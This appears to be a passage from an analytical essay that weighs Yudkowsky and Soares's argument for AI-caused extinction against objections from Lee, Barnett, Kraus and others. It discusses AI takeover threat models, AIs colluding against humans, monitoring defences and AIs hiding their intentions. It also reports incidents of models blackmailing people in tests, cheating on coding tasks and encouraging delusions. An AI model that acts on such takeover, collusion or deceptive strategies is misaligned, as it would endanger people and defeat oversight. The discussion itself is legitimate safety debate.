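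The good behaviour of current models seems to count against the premise that superhuman AI would have alien aims. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this behaviour is weak evidence about a model's aims, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could dismiss any evidence of good aims this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but you wouldn't believe it without specific evidence. Their objection is partly fair, but we know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison people, and we have no experience of superintelligent AI. This lack of experience is a reason to be unsure of the AI's aims, but it doesn't by itself make alien aims likely.

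The book describes an AI's eventual preferences as practically impossible to predict and as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both can be true. You can't predict the winning lottery number, but you can be almost certain it won't be yours. The comparison works only if aims compatible with ours are as rare among the likely results of training as your number is among the tickets. Developers are trying to make training produce aims like ours, so it isn't a fair lottery, and the disagreement is mainly about how far they succeed.

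The inconsistent failures of language models raise another doubt, because an AI that fails differently each time may have no steady aim at all.

### Why its aims might exclude us

An AI with strange aims would not necessarily kill anyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably would, for two reasons. People use materials and energy that the AI could put to other uses, and they might build a rival superintelligence. If the AI wants an unlimited amount of something, even something harmless, it will eventually want those materials too. It wouldn't need to hate people, because their deaths could be a side effect.

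Thorstad's bank example is an objection to this premise as well as to instrumental convergence. An AI might value something strange but also care enough about people not to destroy them for it, or want only a limited amount of it. Nielsen suggested that a superintelligence might occupy a niche where it hardly competes with us. Humans and bacteria can both be called dominant on Earth, depending on how you define dominance. He also suggested that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

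These examples show that great intelligence doesn't have to lead to a wish for control, but we can't infer from them how likely it is to do so. People have driven many species to extinction without competing with them for anything in particular, so even a small overlap between niches could be dangerous. The premise is strongest for an AI with unlimited aims and no concern for people, but developers would first have to produce one.

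### Whether it could overcome all opposition

The online companion to the book's sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". The journalist Timothy Lee considers this the weakest part of the argument. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he objects that chess is a poor model for a struggle over the world. Chess players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. The players also start with equal resources, so a small difference in ability can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

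Lee gives the example of the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments provided uranium plants and intercepted messages.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the difference between Fermi and Roosevelt is tiny compared with the difference between humanity and a superintelligence. They compare a war between the two to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Leela's odds matches lend some support to both sides, but nobody knows how much extra intelligence would make up for starting without money, factories or an army.

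Lee's other main objection, which is a good one, is that people fighting a superhuman AI could use other AI systems. A weak chess player who runs a copy of the opponent's engine and plays its moves has about an even chance of winning. Lee expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so its opponents would be humans advised by the second-best AI.

The book's reply, as Kraus reports it, is that people wouldn't know how to steer the helper AIs either, and that the AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Such cooperation isn't far-fetched, given how readily agents joined forces in the attack on Hugging Face. But the reply depends on the premise about what the AI wants. Lee's objection is strong if developers can give some advanced AIs good aims. If they can't control the aims of any, helper AIs will be unreliable and people will be much easier to defeat.

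Kraus also suggests simpler defences. Cheap language models could monitor an advanced AI's messages for signs of a plot, AI companies could make it harder to steal a copy of a model, and biology laboratories could improve their security. None of these would be certain to work, but the premise is that the AI can overcome all of them together.

### Limits from chaos

Understanding AI also argues that some systems, such as living organisms, battles and elections, are too complex for anyone to understand fully or control, however clever they are. Chaos is one reason this could be true, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially, and thinking harder about the same measurements doesn't help. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately gives only about ten more days of useful forecasts, since ten doublings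 multiply an error by 1,024.

However, an agent can often control something it can't forecast, by responding to changes as a thermostat does. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to design its technology with enough safety margin to work despite any remaining uncertainty. Chaos is therefore a bigger problem for a long plan that has to work without corrections than for an AI that can watch what happens and adjust. An AI trying to stay hidden might not be able to adjust freely.

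Lee notices a tension in the book. It says that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail, but it also predicts that a superintelligence would learn within a week how to design new forms of life. One possible answer is that design is easier than predicting evolution, because a designer can choose parts that behave predictably. The designer would still have to find out which parts those are, and Lee thinks slow experiments limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. The authors reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, rely on simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy.

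These arguments weaken the premise that the AI could overcome all opposition, especially if it is only slightly more capable than people. They don't bear on what the AI would want.

### Whether anyone can test the forecast

Barnett and colleagues object more generally that the theory behind the forecast makes no predictions anyone can test before it is too late. The novice's belief that Kasparov will win could be proved wrong in Kasparov's next game, but if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be alive to confirm it.

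Yudkowsky and Soares have listed incidents that they think fit their theory of "alien drives". Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and encouraged users' delusions, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human kinds of bad behaviour, and that Hitler was a human. They think the theory would most naturally predict that people would already have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which has rarely if ever happened.

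The same incidents can support either story, which suggests they are poor tests of both. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter either, because each side could cite it. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating to get a reward as one of the more plausible risks, and the agents' most common motive fits that description, while Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that no human had given the agents the aim of hacking the site.

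The complaint applies mainly to the premise about what the AI wants. Early evidence about the other two premises is easier to find. Researchers can measure whether AI agents get better at defeating human defences, and tests like those of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues can show whether more capable models seek power at other people's expense more often. A theory can also be true even if nobody can test it in time. But an untested theory doesn't justify the kind of confidence we have in Kasparov, which comes from hundreds of games.

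Yudkowsky and Soares expect early tests to be of little use because they would be run on AIs too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Past some point, they argue, an AI would succeed if it tried, so the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the division will be so sharp. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. If AI systems spend years at that stage, they argue, people will see problems and correct them. Kraus also finds it unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp division.

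The book's online supplement answers with an analogy to dragons. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because they would attack once they were all fully grown. This argument works only if every dragon hides its intentions until then. If a few attacked too early, people would have some warning while the rest were still small.
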